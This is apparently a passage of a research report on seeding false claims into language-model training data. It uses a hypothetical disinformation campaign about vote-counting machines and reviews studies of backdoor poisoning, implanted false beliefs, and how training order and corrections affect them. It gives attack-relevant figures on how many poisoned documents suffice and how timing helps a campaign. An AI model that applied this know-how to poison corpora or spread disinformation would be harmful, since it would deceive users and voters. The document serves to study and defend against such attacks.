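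Blocking has not lowered every measure of web text quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb for educational value and found that the share with a good score rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Old crawls also keep what a site published before it started blocking. Blocking mostly removes new reporting, which a model would need to correct a false story about a recent event.

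Some developers can buy that reporting. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other papers have licensing agreements that let in OpenAI's crawlers, while they block others. A company with enough money can therefore train on journalism that a university or a small firm working from Common Crawl will not have. This supports DFRLab's view that open models are more exposed to propaganda than those of the largest laboratories, though the difference depends on which licenses each developer has bought.

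In the example of the counting machines, blocking could raise the group's share of the pages about them. Suppose that everyone else is a reputable news site and blocks Common Crawl at the rate Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found for such sites, while the group blocks it at the rate they found for misinformation sites. The group's share would rise from 75% to 85% for the model with the July cutoff, and from 13% to 22% for the model with the October cutoff. A year later it would be just under 2% instead of 1%. These increases are probably overestimates, since courts, election offices and universities also write about voting machines and may have less reason than newspapers to block crawlers. Blocking would matter most in the weeks just after the vote, when nearly all the other pages about the machines are news reports.

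## How much seeded text it takes to change a belief

If a crawler fetched all 300 of the group's pages about the counting machines, between about 2 and 160 of them would pass the published filters. That might be enough if changing a belief takes a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus. But the planted text might instead have to reach a certain share of the whole corpus, which would make most seeding impractical, or a certain share of the text on its own subject, which would make obscure subjects easy targets. Researchers know fairly well which of these applies to backdoors, but they have only a partial answer for beliefs.

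### Two hundred and fifty documents

Early researchers on pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would make larger corpora safer. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

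Souly and colleagues counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher when a text is less probable according to a language model. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the backdoor failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the documents' smaller share of the corpus.

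They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and the rate made little difference.

The number 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, though. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a more complicated one in a model with 4 billion parameters. It survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.1% but almost vanished at 0.01%, which was still about 10 million tokens. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that, in fine-tuning, replacing poisoned examples with clean ones can strengthen a backdoor. One model trained on 100,000 poisoned examples showed the planted behaviour at most 4% of the time, while a run with 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones produced it 92% of the time. With only 500 poisoned examples,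 adding clean ones eventually lowered the rate. So, at least in fine-tuning, neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share determines the outcome alone.

### Why a claim is harder to plant than a trigger

Unlike a backdoor's trigger phrase, a claim that counting machines alter votes can face a lot of competing text. Pages from election offices, newspapers and rival parties train the model to continue sentences about the machines in other ways. If a model reproduced the proportions in its training text, its probability of repeating the claim would equal the claim's share of the text on that question. With 250 pages making the claim, the model would be likely to repeat it if there were 100 other pages, but very unlikely to if there were 30,000.

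Models do not reproduce those proportions exactly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines models trained on contradictory answers to the same problems, and measures how much of their probability goes to the correct one:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over all the false answers)

The sum matters because the usual test compares the correct answer with one false answer at a time. Suppose half the texts give the correct answer and the other half are divided evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer would win every comparison by ten to one, even though the model had no tendency to prefer the truth. With all the false answers included, the correct answer's share was about 5 points above the neutral level when the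 errors followed no pattern. It was about 7 points below when the errors followed a rule the model could learn, though the correct answer still had a higher probability than the false answer the rule selected.

This makes it less likely that models filter out falsehoods by themselves. A campaign's pages all give the same account of an event, so they lack the main weakness of honest mistakes, which tend to contradict one another.

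Facts also seem to need more text than triggers, even when nothing contradicts them. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added descriptions of invented entities to the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adjusted the amount during training to keep the model's knowledge close to a target. This took 26 million tokens, about 60 times as many as in the 250 documents, and the finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The comparison is loose, because those tokens covered more than one entity and the target was modest. But it is a reason to doubt that a few hundred pages would teach a model much about an unfamiliar subject.

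### Preferences planted in pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to plant beliefs in pretraining and check whether they survived post-training. The team trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. Three of the four attacks used triggers. The fourth planted answers to 50 comparisons between rival products and 50 between facts. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were all false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The team wrote 50 questions for each comparison, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing. An attack succeeded if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite.

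After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers about both products and facts. When asked, the largest model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both. The corpus must have contained many correct statements about the size of Texas, so correct text does not always prevent a model from learning a false claim.

Zhang and colleagues tested changes to beliefs only at 0.1% of the training data. They tested 0.001% only for the gibberish backdoor, because training more models would have cost too much. People sometimes cite this work as showing that 0.001% is enough, but it doesn't show that for beliefs.

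Graf and colleagues tested lower rates in their experiments with rival companies, where the planted text took the form of short questions and answers. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model would do so about half the time. In a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.001% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%, a gain of 11.2 points. After instruction tuning, only 2.3 points remained. With 100 times as much planted text, the gain was 19.0 points in the base model but only 2.6 after tuning, so a user of the finished assistant would notice almost no effect from the extra text.

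Readers can also use Graf and colleagues' figures to separate the amount of planted text from its share of the corpus. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens can be calculated from the model's size and the poison rate.

| Model size | Share of corpus planted | Planted tokens (approximate) | Shift in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
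| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

Similar amounts of planted text shifted the two models about equally, even though the larger model's corpus was 11 times as large and presumably contained about 11 times as many ordinary sentences about the companies. This resembles Souly and colleagues' result for backdoors, and it is the best evidence that the number of documents matters for beliefs too.

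However, the researchers tested each base model in the same question-and-answer format as the planted text. Few ordinary web pages consist only of a question about whether Boeing is better than Airbus and an answer. The format may therefore have acted somewhat like a trigger, since the training data contained little other text in that format to compete with the planted text. After instruction tuning, the researchers used the assistant's chat format for the tests, which may be one reason so much of the effect disappeared.

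### What survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs lasted through post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that they mostly faded, especially in larger models. The amount of planted text does not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus and covered 100 comparisons, with about a million tokens for each. At the highest planting rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on roughly 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies, yet it kept less of the effect than a much smaller model did.

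Repetition may be part of the explanation. Graf and colleagues used only 40 different examples in each experiment, so at the highest rate the model must have processed each one tens of thousands of times. It could have memorized those sentences without acquiring a preference that carried over to a different format. Zhang and colleagues also used 40 questions for each comparison, but they repeated them far less and wrote them in the chat formats of five existing models.

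The post-training also differed. Zhang and colleagues used public collections of conversations and human preferences, while Graf and colleagues made two passes through newer chat and safety data prepared for Olmo 3. This seems the most likely cause, because changing how a model answers questions could easily disturb its preference between two carmakers, but neither team tried the other's post-training method. Graf and colleagues also averaged over only three pairs of companies, so one unusual pair could have changed their results substantially.

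Other planted behaviours vary just as much in how well they survive later training. Ordinary safety training removed a backdoor that Zhang and colleagues designed to make models comply with harmful requests, but the gibberish backdoor persisted. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the shift towards the Chinese government persisted after instruction training. Post-training therefore gives some protection against seeding, but nobody can yet predict how much of the effect will remain in a particular commercial model.

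### Mixing true and false text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on short texts about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. The texts imitated news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other kinds of writing. Each text gave either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one, and the researchers varied the proportion of correct to wrong texts.

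When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the range from 50% to 100%, which does not match the paper's detailed results.) The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched answers rather than becoming less certain.

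The training settings imply that each fact had more than 400 false texts in the 50% condition. That is well above the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor, yet the models gave the false answer only about a third of the time. An equal number of true texts, together with what the models had already learned, prevented most of the effect.

Often, a model preferred the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switched within a short interval. If ordinary pretraining works the same way, an auditor could test a model and find no trace of a campaign, even though a little more of the same text would have changed the answer.

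The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to seeding. The training text was entirely about the 52 facts, so no unrelated text diluted it. The researchers also kept the total amount of text fixed, so each added false text replaced a true one, which means the results cannot show whether the models responded to the number of false texts or to their share.

### Events after the cutoff

The models in Churina and colleagues' study had already learned the capital of France, but a model can't have learned the facts of an event that took place after its training data ended. The most useful work on this second case uses synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers developed the method mainly for safety research, for example to test how a model behaves when it has a false belief about its situation.

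*Believe It or Not* used the method to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been post-trained. Each implantation used 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The researchers sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible they would seem to the model beforehand.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the model already has |
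|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly rules it out |

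The researchers then tested how deep the beliefs went. One set of tests checked whether a model applied an implanted claim in other tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another set challenged the model by telling it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue with it over four turns. Finally, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to see whether the implanted claim looked more like statements the model treated as true or as false.

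Most claims passed most of these tests, but the egregious ones were fragile. A model that used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems could still identify the law as wrong when asked to criticise a text containing it. More plausible claims also needed less text. In runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models had largely accepted the more plausible claims, while belief in the egregious ones kept increasing with more documents. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained about 60% of the variation in how well training instilled that claim.

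Events after the cutoff are the closest match to pre-seeding. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use the same four classes and explain that the model has "no prior to overcome" for these events. In the strictest test in *Believe It or Not*, probes could identify most implanted falsehoods but none about events after the cutoff. The falsehoods about those events looked the same as real knowledge in the model's internal activity.

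The high scores for this class need cautious interpretation, though. The researchers created the false claims by denying surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The original model already found many of these denials plausible, so its score was high before training. On open questions, the original model also declined to answer about half the time because the event was after its cutoff, and the trained model declined about a fifth of the time. The scores exclude these refusals.

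Even before an event, a model's training data covers related subjects. It may contain nothing about a new counting machine but a great deal about elections, audits and fraud. A claim that the vote will be close fits that material and may need little supporting text, while a claim that the machines secretly alter votes may be closer to the subtle class, or even the egregious one. A campaign would therefore probably do better with a slight distortion than with a sensational lie.

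The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents also does not apply directly to the open web. In the experiments, these documents were half the text in a short final stage of training, and nothing else in that stage contradicted them. In pretraining, they would be scattered among billions of others. The method also disrupts a model more than ordinary training does. Sutradhar and Roger trained separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and found that the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

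Changing a model's attitudes may take much more text than teaching it facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. This was at least 40 times as much text as it took to teach a plausible false fact, but the belief remained shallow and did not prevent the wider misbehaviour the researchers had hoped to avoid.

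### Repeating a claim and acting on it

The amount of text needed also depends on what counts as a changed belief. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capitals, 1,000 for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The same models were then tested in a game, where a fixed procedure picked a country's capital from eight cards using only a model's answers to questions such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. Training on the false statements increased how often the procedure picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

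So 1,000 statements can change an answer almost completely but have only a small effect on decisions that depend on it. A test that asks only the direct question would greatly exaggerate the change. Such a test can also miss a change. In some runs, a model still preferred the true capital when asked directly, but picked the false one more often in the game.

Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used real misinformation. Facebook posts during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model further on text that included 100 short passages from such posts, 1.76% of the total. They then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires, usually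 without mentioning arson. The model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a fact-checker who searched a model's answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts. In passages that the researchers wrote themselves, the phrase "arrests for arson" was enough to teach the false story even when it appeared next to the correct figure of 24.

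The passages contained only about 4,500 tokens, far fewer than in any other successful experiment here. But the model processed them in a short run at the end of its training, when text tends to have more influence. The results also varied, from 2 of 12 answers in one run to 8 of 12 in another. These results are better evidence of what a model retains from a false story than of how little text a campaign would need.

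### Number, share of the corpus, or share of the topic

People usually describe these risks as percentages of a whole corpus. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, summarises a study by its researchers as showing that corrupting 0.001% of training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. Even that small share of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 150 million tokens, or 300,000 documents of 500 tokens each. At the same length per page, the roughly 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl would supply about an eighth of that amount before any filtering, and the 300 pages about counting machines would supply a thousandth.

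A recent theory also describes the effect of poisoning in terms of the share of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their corpus contained corrupted text. They found that the damage approximately followed a simple formula:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and Δ is how much worse the poisoned model predicts clean text, measured as the relative increase in perplexity. C and a are constants fitted to the results. Δ is roughly proportional to the poison rate raised to the power a, which is not a whole number.

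This surprised the researchers, because they could prove that the power would generally be 2 for a model that responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, so halving the poison would reduce the damage to a quarter. They suggest that rare examples cause the difference, because they carry useful information but are hard to separate from poison. In a simplified model that the researchers could solve exactly, the power depends on how common extreme examples are, described by a number q (a higher q means fewer extremes). The power is q/(q + 2) when data are limited relative to what the model has to learn, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. If q is 4, reducing the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage about fivefold with limited data and about thirtyfold with plentiful data.

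The theory describes how well a model predicts clean text in general and does not directly address beliefs. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than studies of targeted attacks do. A model could learn a completely false account of one election without becoming measurably worse at predicting clean text, so the formula cannot be used to estimate how many pages would change an answer about the counting machines.

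For that question, share of the corpus has the least support of the three measures. It did not matter for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and in Graf and colleagues' base models it predicted the shift much less well than the amount of planted text did. Experiments at 0.001% may have worked because even that small share contained enough text. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it was about 520,000 tokens, which would be only 0.0000035% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Applying the same percentage to commercial models therefore probably overestimates how much text a campaign needs.

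Choosing between the other two measures is harder. The evidence suggests that a model needs a minimum amount of text to learn a claim, probably thousands of documents rather than hundreds if they are scattered through pretraining. Above that minimum, the claim's share of the text on its topic seems to matter more, because true and false statements about the same thing compete directly. Churina and colleagues' results fit this explanation, as does the ease of implanting claims that nothing contradicts. But Graf and colleagues' base models shifted by similar amounts even when the competing text had probably grown elevenfold, which is evidence against it. None of the published experiments covered here trained models from scratch with a fixed number of false documents and a varying number of true ones on the same subject, which would be needed to decide between the two measures.

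If both conditions apply, the group with 300 pages would probably fail with all three models, because too few of its pages would survive filtering. A group with 10,000 distinct pages might have enough. Its pages would also make up nearly all the text about the machines in July, and about a quarter of it a year after the vote. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time when half of the texts were false, but those models had learned the right answers before the false texts arrived. A model that first learns about the counting machines from the group's pages would not have learned the right answers beforehand.

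## Whether later coverage overrides earlier text

Most models do not train on texts in the order people published them. In the counting-machine example, the group publishes in April and the country votes in October, so almost nobody contradicts the group's account for six months. For most models, this gap does not mean that they learn the group's account first and that later reports must then displace it.

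### Publication order and training order

Developers normally shuffle a corpus before pretraining, so a model can train on a report from October on the first day and a planted page from April on the last. The model with the October cutoff therefore has no early stage in which it trains only on the group's version, and publishing first gives the group no head start in training.

The two orders do coincide when a developer trains a finished model further on newer text. If the developer of the July model updated it in November with text from August to October, the model would have learned the group's account before any report of the vote. The orders also coincide in chronological pretraining, where the developer arranges the corpus by date from the start, but so far this is mainly a research method.

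*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared chronological and shuffled pretraining on web text from Common Crawl. The researchers trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each, one on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in random order and the other on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order. They tested both on 7,167 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The models had to rank the right answer above others, many of which had been right in neighbouring years.

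The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020. It scored close to chance on facts from 2024, although its corpus included crawls from that year. The researchers saved a copy of the chronological model after each year of crawls. Each copy did best on facts from the year just before its data ended and worse on older facts. Existing open models, including Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, did worse on recent facts, much as the shuffled model did. The chronological and shuffled models scored about the same on general tests.

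Fabre and colleagues suspect that models trained on a shuffled corpus learn older facts better because those facts appear in more crawls. They did not test this separately, but if they are right, publishing early does help, through repetition. A page published on 1 April could appear in seven monthly crawls by the end of October, while a report on the vote could appear in only one. Removing duplicates across crawls, as the Olmo 3 team does, eliminates this advantage for a page that never changes, but not for a claim that people keep restating in new words. Because models trained on shuffled data did poorly on recent facts, one with an October cutoff may also learn too little from accurate reports of the vote to counter the planted pages.

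The comparison slightly favors date order, because only the chronological model had text from 2025, when people were still writing about 2024. The value of date order also depended on how well known the subject was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the right answer, the chronological model's written answers about 2024 scored about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half. A counting machine used in one country would probably be in that half.

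### Text placed late in training

Even in a shuffled corpus, a page's influence depends on when the model sees it, because models retain some parts of their training better than others. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this by running finished models back over their training text in the original order and checking how well they predicted each batch. The models, which had between 111 million and 3.9 billion parameters, usually did best on batches from fairly late in training. They predicted early batches about as poorly as text they had never trained on.

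Part of the explanation is in the way the standard training software changes the weights. At each step it adds a new adjustment and also shrinks all the weights slightly, so older adjustments fade. The contribution of step i to the finished model is:

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, which sets the size of the adjustment, λ is the strength of the shrinking, and T is the last step. Early adjustments are shrunk many times, and they can also lose their usefulness as the rest of the weights change. The final adjustments are barely shrunk, but developers have usually lowered the learning rate close to zero by then, so those adjustments are tiny. The best-retained text is therefore often from shortly before the end. To test this, Bergsma and colleagues inserted the same block of code-rich text at ten different positions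 in otherwise identical runs. The models became best at predicting new text of that kind when the block was placed where the measurements had indicated.

An outside publisher cannot choose where a page falls in a shuffled corpus, so on average planted and accurate pages benefit equally from their position. Developers control the order of training data, and several save selected text for the end. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 40 million tokens while increasing the share of very high-quality sources. Meta also added recent web pages during the main part of pretraining, according to a summary in *GroverGPT* (2025), which describes a model built on Llama. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that the last trillion tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B came from a different mix, mostly the best sources from earlier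 in training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues saved some valuable sources for the midtraining stage, which used under 2% of all the tokens, because those sources were too small to make a difference in pretraining.

These practices probably favour accurate coverage of an election over planted pages, because a newspaper investigation or a court ruling is more likely to count as high quality than a page on an unknown site. But adding recent pages late in training could help the group influence the July model, since the group wrote most of the recent pages about the machines at that point.

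The very last tokens a model trains on may also matter less than developers expect. Meta found that its largest Llama 3 model did no better on a set of school maths problems when the end of its training included similar problems from the same collection. Bergsma and colleagues predict that text in that position has little effect on the model, which may explain the result.

### Updating a model with new facts

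When a developer updates a finished model, the model trains on the true reports after the planted claim, and its original training affects how easily they replace it. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) studied this with generated biographies of at least 25,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. Each person appeared 1,000 times between 2000 and 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, while employers changed fairly often. The researchers trained models with 110 million to 682 million parameters, either with each person's records in date order or with all the records shuffled.

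The chronological models retained people's latest details but had lost most of the earlier ones. Models trained on shuffled records with dates could answer questions about any year. Zhao and Zhu attribute this to which records appear close together in training. In date order, one person's neighbouring records nearly always agree, so a model can predict the employer without using the year. In shuffled order, records naming different employers for the same person appear close together, so the model has to connect each employer with a year to predict it correctly.

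The researchers then trained each model on a single new fact, for instance that someone worked at PepsiCo when the model's answer was Google. They counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one. The chronological models took 27–58% fewer steps than the shuffled ones. The reduction was greatest in the largest models trained on undated records, which took 49 steps after chronological training and 118 after shuffled training.

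A short formula predicted the number of steps, N, well (its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real counts):

N ≈ D / (η × A × g)

D, the gap the update has to close, is the old answer's log probability minus the new answer's. η is again the learning rate, A is a constant that the researchers fitted once for all the models, and g measures how strongly the new fact pulls on the weights at the first step. The chronological models' main advantage was a larger g, which made them close the gap about 2.5 times as fast on average. They did not always start with a smaller gap.

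This suggests that true reports can replace a planted claim in either kind of model, but that a model trained on shuffled text needs more training on them, up to about 2.4 times as much in these experiments. That is not a serious obstacle for a developer who has decided to correct something. A drawback of chronological training is that the most recent account tends to override earlier ones, whether or not it is true. A group could exploit this by publishing more false pages after the audits.

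The experiment differs from seeding in two ways. The earlier employers were correct for their years, so a model could learn the old and new facts without contradiction. In seeding, the group and the auditors disagree about the same vote. Each update in the experiment also contained only the fact that needed changing, which is rarely true of a month's news.

The result extends beyond small models trained from scratch. Zhao and Zhu further trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on dated records, shuffling the older ones and keeping each person's recent ones in order. The model's accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Later corrections took a little over half as many steps as they did after training on the same records fully shuffled. A developer could therefore keep a model's knowledge of the past and still make it easier to update.

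### Traces of training order

A model might handle contradictory accounts better if it could identify which one it learned last. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that models retain some information about the order in which they learned things. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions and answers in sequence. Each set covered different famous people, and the researchers replaced every name with a random string so that the model could not draw on information from its earlier training.

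They then trained probes on the model's internal activity to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on names left out of their training, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart. After some extra training, the model itself could identify which set a name came from with about 80% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain these results.

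Information about the training order also faded slowly. After the researchers trained the model on all six sets mixed together for another 30 passes, the probes could still distinguish the first set from the last about 63% of the time. When they instead repeated one of the earlier sets alone at the end, its names moved to the "most recent" position. Giving a set 15 passes instead of five also made it look more recent, so a model might represent a claim repeated often in training as a recent one.

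This would help little against pre-seeding in an ordinary pretraining run. The probes detect training order, and shuffling removes any connection between training order and publication order. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the six sets from the beginning, the probes did no better than guessing. A model trained on a shuffled corpus would need another clue, such as a date in the text, to identify the group's pages as older than the audits. A model updated monthly might have usable information about order, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether models prefer the more recent of two conflicting accounts.

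### Further training on other subjects

Most of the text a model trains on after a planted claim is unrelated to it, and earlier research suggested that this unrelated text would be enough to weaken the claim. Chang, Park and colleagues found that facts inserted during pretraining fade as training continues (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024).

A claim that a model has learned thoroughly may not fade, though. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, then gave some of them another 2,048 updates on geography statements about other countries. Before these updates, 121 of 165 answers began with the false capital, and afterwards 146 did. The increase may mean only that the models were more likely to begin an answer with a city, but the false capitals had clearly not gone away. In single runs, a Llama model retained 11 of 12 false capitals and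 a Gemma model retained all 12 after training on fresh text that did not correct them. Heavy repetition probably helps explain why the false capitals persisted, since the models in the first test had trained on 1,000 false statements about each capital.

The stage at which a model learns something can also affect how long the model retains it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. In one version, the models trained first on general web text, then on music text and finally on chemistry text. Some also had music text mixed into the first stage. After the second stage, all the small models predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry stage, those that had trained on music from the beginning had forgotten less.

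This was not simply because those models had trained on more music text. When Feng and colleagues kept the total amount of music text fixed and moved some of it into the first stage, the models were worse at music right after the second stage but better after the third.

The study measured how well models predict a whole field's text, so it is only indirect evidence about a single claim. Most experiments on false beliefs, including Tian and Rizoiu's, add the false text in a short burst after pretraining. If the study's result also holds for single claims, these experiments may underestimate how long a claim lasts when it is spread through pretraining. A developer who tested a model only right after training would not notice the difference.

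### Training on the correct answer

Training on the truth works much better than waiting for a false claim to fade. Tian and Rizoiu tested this after replacing every true statement about a capital with a false one, and again after adding false statements beside the true ones. In both cases, they then trained the models on the true statements and repeated two tests, asking for the capital directly and using the model's yes-or-no answers to pick it from eight cards.

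In the replacement experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. In the card game, however, they picked the right capital just 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction. A developer who checked only the direct comparisons would therefore have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

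Only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital, however, so the false belief had not survived in some hidden form. The models had stopped giving useful yes-or-no answers, and said "true" about half the time whether or not the statement was true. Before the correction, the right capital had won 81–94% of the games, even though the models had learned false ones. So the correction itself caused this failure, but only in models that had earlier been trained on false capitals. Compared with the same amount of further training on other text, the correction lowered accuracy by 27 to 72 percentage points more in those models than in the clean ones.

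This striking result comes from a narrow test of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained three times, each time with a different set of 11 capitals. Tian and Rizoiu had planned to test nine combinations of models and types of fact. In six, even the clean models played the game too badly to be useful, and in two more, some of the clean models became too weak during the later training. For those combinations, nobody can separate the effect of the false statements from the effect of extra training.

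The effect was smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. Corrected models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, whether or not they had learned the false one. Accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7% in the models with false training, but the differences from the clean models were positive in some cases and negative in others. This setup is closer to the open web, where planted pages rarely replace accurate ones.

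Even here, the correction did not fully remove the false claim. The corrected models favoured the true capital by a much smaller margin than the clean ones did. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to use the false capital, the corrected models did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the clean models. Reviving a corrected claim might therefore be easier than planting it the first time, although the study did not test this.

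A correction can also last through later training. In the single runs of Llama and Gemma, the researchers followed the true statements with another 512,000 tokens that did not mention the capitals. Afterwards, neither model gave a false capital in any of its 48 tests.

The subject of the later coverage therefore matters more than its date. In the counting-machine example, 30,000 other pages about the machines exist a year after the vote. An audit reporting that the machines counted correctly directly contradicts the planted claim, as the true statements about capitals did. An article about the machines' price or the company's new chief executive does not address the claim, and is more like the statements about the geography of other countries. If most later articles are of this second kind, a count of pages will overstate how much of the coverage contradicts the planted claim. The experiments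 also used thousands of plain, repeated statements of the truth, while journalists often report a false claim at length before saying that it is wrong.

### The number and the story

Most planted claims are more complex than the name of a capital. False Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires, for example, combined an inflated number with a story about arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on these posts mixed with neutral text, and it did not retain the two parts equally well. (They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) When they asked it early in training how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, 22 of 48 replies gave 183, the number in the posts, but only three did by the end.

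The decisions based on those replies did not improve. Tian and Rizoiu checked each number against two limits, 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Of the 22 replies that had given 183, 15 changed to 133, which is also above both limits. Overall, wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Some of this rise was unrelated to the posts, since wrong results also rose with neutral training, from 55 to 68. But the models trained on the false posts finished with the most wrong results.

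The arson story lasted better than the number. At the end of training, more than half of the answers that claimed arson arrests did not give the figure of 183. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, in which the gist of a text outlasts exact details, and to research finding that people find it especially hard to give up a false causal explanation for an event. The comparison is suggestive, but the experiment covered only one family of claims and three training runs.

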